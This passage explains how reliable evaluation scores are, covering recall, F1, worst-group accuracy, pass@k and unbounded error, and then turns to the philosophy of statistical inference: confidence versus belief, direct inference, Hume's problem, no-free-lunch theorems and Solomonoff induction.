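Replacing one of $n$ examples changes the test-set error by at most $1/n$, but some other common scores are much more sensitive. The table compares five scores on a test with 1,000 independent examples.

| Score | Most that replacing one example can change it | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.1 points | 1,000 |
| Recall, with 20 positive cases | 5 points | 20 |
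| Lowest accuracy among ten groups of 100 | 1 point | 100 per group |
| Share of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts | 0.1 points | 1,000, not 16,000 |
| Mean squared error without an upper limit | no limit | depends on the rarest large errors |

Recall is the share of positive cases, such as spam messages, that a model finds. If 20 of 1,000 messages are spam, exchanging a spam message that the filter catches for one that it misses lowers recall by 5 points. But a random sample could contain just one spam message, and the same exchange would then lower recall from 100% to 0%, so McDiarmid's inequality for all 1,000 messages gives no useful bound. If we take the number of spam messages as given, recall is an ordinary average of 20 independent results and still concentrates, with a Hoeffding margin of 30 points. If the filter catches 18 of the 20, the Wilson interval runs from 70%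 to 97%.

A Hoeffding margin of 5 points on recall takes about 740 spam messages, or 37,000 messages in total if 2% are spam. Collecting extra spam on purpose reduces that total. It also changes the mix of messages, which distorts the measured accuracy but not the recall, provided that the extra spam is typical.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flagged messages that are spam), not an average over examples. If the filter catches 18 of the 20 spam messages and also flags two harmless ones, its F1 score is 90%, and missing one more spam message would lower it to 87%. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that bootstrap intervals for F1 contained the true value too rarely. They recommend a Bayesian interval based on the counts of each kind of correct and incorrect decision.

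A finite test tends to underestimate worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group of users or inputs. Suppose that a model is right 90% of the time in each of ten groups and the test has 100 examples per group. The lowest of the ten scores will average about 85%, because it comes from the group whose score fell furthest below 90% by chance. The score still concentrates, but around a value below the true 90%. The union bound gives a margin of error of 17 points that holds for all ten groups at once. Narrowing it to 5 points takes about 1,200 examples per group, or 12,000 in total.

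The best result over several attempts at a single task does not concentrate, because one success is enough to change the score from 0 to 1. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt will succeed at least once in 16 independent attempts 56% of the time. The average of this score over many independent tasks, called pass@16, concentrates as well as accuracy does, with the number of tasks as the sample size. But it estimates a different quantity from accuracy, since a model with a 5% chance on every task has an expected accuracy of 5% and an expected pass@16 of 56%.

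Clustering affects pass@16 too. On ten GSM-Symbolic templates with ten problems each, intervals had only 76% coverage even after Qiu's correction, and Qiu advises labelling such intervals as uncalibrated. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes replacing pass@k with an estimate of the success probability and a Bayesian interval, and found that this ranked models more consistently on mathematics competitions. Its rule of declaring a difference only when two intervals do not overlap is stricter than necessary, because for two equally wide 95% intervals it requires a gap of about 2.8 standard errors of the difference instead of 1.96.

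The mean squared error of house-price predictions has no upper limit, so no bounded-difference inequality applies. Suppose that a model is usually wrong by \$50,000, but for one house in 10,000, a mansion, it is wrong by \$10 million. Its true root mean squared error is about \$112,000. About 90% of test sets of 1,000 houses contain no such mansion and give an estimate of \$50,000. The rest give about \$320,000 or more. Miller notes that the normal approximation requires only finite variance and a large number of questions. Both conditions hold here for a large enough test, but a standard error of 10% of the mean squared error requires about 640,000 houses.

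One remedy is to cap the loss. If no error counts for more than \$1 million, Hoeffding's inequality applies again, though the score then gives little information about errors on mansions. Another is to report the median error. Each house's error either lies below a given value or does not, so the binomial distribution gives an interval for the median without any limit on the errors. For 1,000 independent houses, the 95% interval runs from the 469th smallest error to the 532nd.

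If the houses come from a few neighbourhoods, the median needs its own design effect, based on how strongly houses in the same neighbourhood tend to fall on the same side of it, and other percentiles need different ones. In a document experiment in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 rows of clustered data were equivalent to about 217 independent observations at the median and about 621 at the 95th percentile.

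## What the guarantee lets one believe about a particular result

Suppose a spam filter labels 900 of 1,000 test messages correctly. The test meets every condition for the guarantee, since the messages are independent draws from the mail the filter will handle and nobody changed the filter after seeing them. Hoeffding's inequality directly addresses only how close the filter's true accuracy is to 90%, not whether the filter is good or will label the next message correctly. Even on accuracy, it describes samples in general rather than this particular sample.

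### From 95% of samples to this sample

With a 95% margin, the user's reasoning goes like this:

1. Whatever the model's true accuracy is, at least 95% of samples give a score within the margin of it.
2. This sample came from the random process that premise 1 describes.
3. The user knows nothing else that bears on whether this sample's score is within the margin.
4. If 95% of a group have some property, and someone knows nothing else relevant about one member, that person should be 95% sure that this member has it.
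5. So the user should be at least 95% sure that this score is within the margin.

Premise 1 is a theorem, and premise 2 is the i.i.d. assumption. Premise 4 is a principle about belief, which no theorem about samples can prove. Premise 3 often fails, because the user has seen the score and usually knows something about similar models.

Suppose that a model makes no errors on 30 items. The exact one-sided 95% bound puts its error rate at no more than 9.5%. Suppose also that the tester was sure beforehand that the error rate was either 10% or 1%, and gave odds of 9 to 1 for 10%. A model with a 10% error rate gets 30 items right with probability $0.9^{30} = 0.042$, and a model with a 1% error rate does so with probability $0.99^{30} = 0.740$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the error rate is 10% is now

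$$\frac{9 \times 0.0424}{9 \times 0.0424 + 1 \times 0.7397} = 0.34.$$

The tester should still give about a one-in-three chance to an error rate that the 95% bound rules out.

The guarantee still holds. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 models have a 10% error rate and the other 100 have a 1% error rate. About 38 of the 900 and 74 of the 100 will get a perfect score. The bound is false for those 38, which are 3.8% of all the models and within the 5% the guarantee allows. A single mistake raises the bound to 14.9%, which is above both error rates, so the bound is false only for models with perfect scores. It is false for 34% of those 112 models.

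### Confidence and degree of belief

In *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, Morey, Hoekstra and Rouder (2016) use the term Fundamental Confidence Fallacy for the inference that, because 95% of intervals produced by a method contain the true value, a particular interval has a 95% probability of containing it. They point out that Jerzy Neyman, who invented confidence intervals, never made this inference.

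Frequentists, who use probabilities only for long-run rates, think it is a strength to stop there, because the bound requires no opinion about which error rates are common and people with opposite hunches can accept it. But the long-run rate over all the models tested may not be the one that matters. A regulator who approves every model with a perfect score would approve 112 of the 1,000 models above, and 38 of those would have the higher error rate.

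Bayesians reply that a user wants to know what to think about this model, and that the data can't answer that without a prior. The answer therefore depends on the prior. Suppose the model's error rate is either 1% or 10%, and it gets 30 out of 30 answers right. Someone who started with even odds should now give the 10% rate a probability of 5%, while someone who started with odds of 99 to 1 in favor of the 10% rate should give it 85%.

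Evidentialists hold that beliefs should reflect only the evidence, which seems to leave no room for a prior. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* recounts that some of them represent a state of belief by a set of priors. If the set contains all odds from 1:99 to 99:1, the probability of the higher error rate after the perfect score ranges from 0.06% to 85%. If the set contains all possible odds, no amount of data narrows the range, which critics call inertia.

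A 2017 commentary on the paper by Morey and colleagues, with the same title, *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, suggests that the dispute often makes little practical difference. Someone who starts by treating all error rates as equally likely should be 95.5% sure after the perfect score that the rate is below 9.5%. More data also reduces the disagreement. After 60 right answers, the tester who gave odds of 9 to 1 should give the 10% error rate a probability of only 3%. Confidence and belief differ most when the test is small and the score is surprising.

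### When a frequency may become a belief

Philosophers call the step in premise 4 direct inference. In the made-up population of messages from the first section, 18% are spam, so someone who knows only that a message came from this server should be 18% sure that it is spam. But 70% of the messages with links are spam, so someone who also sees a link in the message should be 70% sure. The hard part is choosing which group, or reference class, to take the percentage from.

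The philosopher Henry Kyburg based his theory of probability on direct inference. Every probability in it comes from knowledge of frequencies, and is often an interval because that knowledge is usually approximate. Under this theory, a tester who knows nothing relevant about similar models may be 95% sure of a 95% bound without having a prior.

The right conclusion for the tester who gave odds of 9 to 1 depends on the source of those odds. If records show that 90% of similar models have a 10% error rate, then 34% is a known frequency among similar models with perfect scores. These models form a narrower reference class, and Kyburg and the Bayesians agree that the tester should use it. If the odds are only a hunch, Kyburg's theory gives them no weight and the tester can remain 95% sure of the bound, while a Bayesian would still count the hunch.

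What people know usually lies somewhere in between. Suppose the records show only that between 50% and 95% of similar models have the higher error rate. The share of false bounds among perfect scores is then between 5% and 52%. Kyburg's successors disagree about whether such vague information about a narrow class should override precise information about a broad one. If even the slightest information is enough, few direct inferences will be justified, since people nearly always know something about the particular case.

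Sometimes one can see from the data which narrower class a result belongs to. In an example that Morey and colleagues use, a submarine 10 metres long lies on the seabed with a rescue hatch exactly in the middle, and two air bubbles rise from random points along it. The stretch between the bubbles contains the hatch half the time, so it is a valid 50% confidence interval. But if the bubbles are 9 metres apart, the hatch must lie between them, and if they are 10 centimetres apart, the chance that it does is about 1%. The rescuers can see the distance, so they should not be 50% sure in either case.

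A test set can contain the same kind of warning. Suppose that 30% of the 1,000 test messages contain links, but the tester knows that only 20% of the server's mail does. The crude filter's expected error rate on such a sample is 12.5%, compared with a true rate of 10%, so the tester has good reason to think that this score is further off than usual.

All of this also applies to Bousquet and Elisseeff's theorem for stable algorithms. Its failure probability is over the draw of the training sample, so someone who has already fitted a model needs premises 3 and 4 to turn that probability into a belief about the model.

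### Does learning theory answer Hume?

Premise 2 raises David Hume's eighteenth-century question of what entitles anyone to expect unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. Logic does not justify this expectation, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Past success does not justify it either, because relying on past success assumes that the future will be like the past.

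Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni proposed a partial answer in *Reliable Reasoning* (2007) and defended it in Abstracta's *Special Issue III* (2009). They take the problem to be whether inductive methods are reliable, meaning likely to lead to correct conclusions. If a class of rules has a finite VC dimension, one can calculate in advance how many examples are enough, whatever the population, for the rule with the lowest training error to be nearly as good as the best rule in the class.

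*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) also counts such results as progress on Hume's problem, and gives a simple version for a finite class of rules $H$. If a rule in the class fits all $m$ training examples, its true error is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{|H|}{\delta}.$$

For a million rules and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, 337 examples are enough.

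The statistician Glenn Shafer objected in the Abstracta symposium that these theorems assume i.i.d. examples, and he quoted a 1703 exchange between Jacob Bernoulli and Leibniz. Bernoulli wrote that if the younger of two people outlived the older in 1,000 pairs and died first in 500, one could safely conclude that the younger is twice as likely to outlive the older as to die first. Leibniz answered that "new diseases attack mankind", so past deaths set no limits on future ones. Shafer added that machine learning researchers routinely shuffle their datasets before using methods that assume a constant distribution, because the data in their original order would fail a test of that assumption.

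Harman and Kulkarni replied that the assumption is reasonable in some applications, such as reading handwritten postcodes, and that the theory works well enough when conditions change slowly. They also said they had never meant the theory as a complete account of inductive reasoning.

I think Shafer's objection succeeds against any claim to have solved Hume's problem. The i.i.d. assumption is a precise way of supposing that the future resembles the sample, and the theorems are only deductions from it. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) describes statistical inferences in general as "inductions which are deductively guaranteed by the probabilistic assumptions of stochastic models".

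Still, a tester can sometimes make the assumption true. If a mail provider uses a random number generator to pick 1,000 messages from an archive of a million, Hoeffding's inequality applies to the archive, whatever the archive contains. The provider faces Hume's question again when it extends the result to next year's mail.

Acting on a prediction can also break the assumption. In their review of the book *Reliable Reasoning*, Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2008) give the example of a rule that predicts lung cancer from nicotine-stained clothes. The rule may be accurate on new people from the same population, but it would fail if a government programme washed everybody's clothes.

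### No free lunch

Even with i.i.d. examples, a close estimate of a model's accuracy does not imply that the model is good. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, concern whether an algorithm can be expected to do better than chance.

In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) explain these theorems with oatmeal that is either tasty or not on each of three mornings. There are eight possible histories and 128 methods for predicting each morning from the ones before. Each method makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in three histories, and three errors in one history. If all eight histories are equally likely, every method has an expected error rate of one half, including the method that always predicts the opposite of what has happened so far.

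Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the averaging, because treating all histories as equally likely amounts to assuming that the past carries no information about the future, and then nothing can be learned. They accept the weaker conclusion that any fixed method of going from data to predictions will fail in some situation where another method would succeed.

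They argue that this does not make all algorithms equally unjustified, because many standard ones take two inputs, the data and a class of functions that the user chooses. A theorem can justify such an algorithm relative to the chosen class. With 10,000 examples and a class of 1,000 functions, picking the function with the lowest training error gives an expected risk within 1.9 percentage points of the best in the class, while picking the one with the highest training error gives an expected risk equally close to the worst. The user still has to justify the choice of class and the i.i.d. assumption, and they concede that Hume's problem remains for both.

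Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, think more can be said about that choice. Suppose a function on the numbers 0 to 18 takes the values 4, 8 and 11 at 4, 8 and 11. The obvious guess is $f(x) = x$, which gives 0 at 0. But $x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$, with arithmetic modulo 19, fits just as well and gives 9 at 0. Each function belongs to a class of 361 functions, so a bound that depends only on class size is the same for both. Experience with earlier problems does not settle the choice between them, because predicting what the next problem will be like from earlier ones is itself a learning problem, and the same theorem applies to it.

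Solomonoff induction averages the predictions of all possible computer programs and gives more weight to shorter ones. If a program has weight $w$, the average gives any sequence of events at least $w$ times the probability that the program gives it, so the average's total logarithmic loss exceeds the program's by at most $\log(1/w)$. For a program 100 bits long, that is about 100 bits in total, or 0.0001 bits per prediction over a million predictions. To avoid an arbitrary choice of programming language, Ebtekar and colleagues measure length relative to all the information the learner already has. Another program can then do much better than the average only if its code contains information about the data that the learner lacks.

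This guarantee needs no i.i.d. assumption, but Ebtekar and colleagues say that it means only that no realistic alternative would predict much better, and that the predictions may still be inaccurate. No computer can carry out the method exactly. The guarantee also does not extend to the 0-1 loss, because for any predictor there is a sequence of zeros and ones on which all its guesses are wrong, although one of the two constant guesses, always 0 or always 1, would be right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues call the evidence that neural networks approximate Solomonoff induction preliminary, so the word "requires" in their title seems too strong.

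### The next prediction

A filter with a true accuracy of 90% still gets one message in ten wrong, and applying the 90% to the next message is another direct inference. For the crude filter, 90% is the right degree of belief until the user sees the message. The figure then drops to 70% if the message contains a link and rises to 95% if it doesn't.

The tester who saw 30 correct answers assigns a 34% probability to an error rate of 10% and a 66% probability to an error rate of 1%. The probability that the next answer is wrong is therefore $0.34 \times 0.10 + 0.66 \times 0.01$, or about 4%. So the tester can be about 96% sure that the next answer will be correct while being only 66% sure that the 95% bound is true. The chance that the next 30 answers are all correct is only about 50%.
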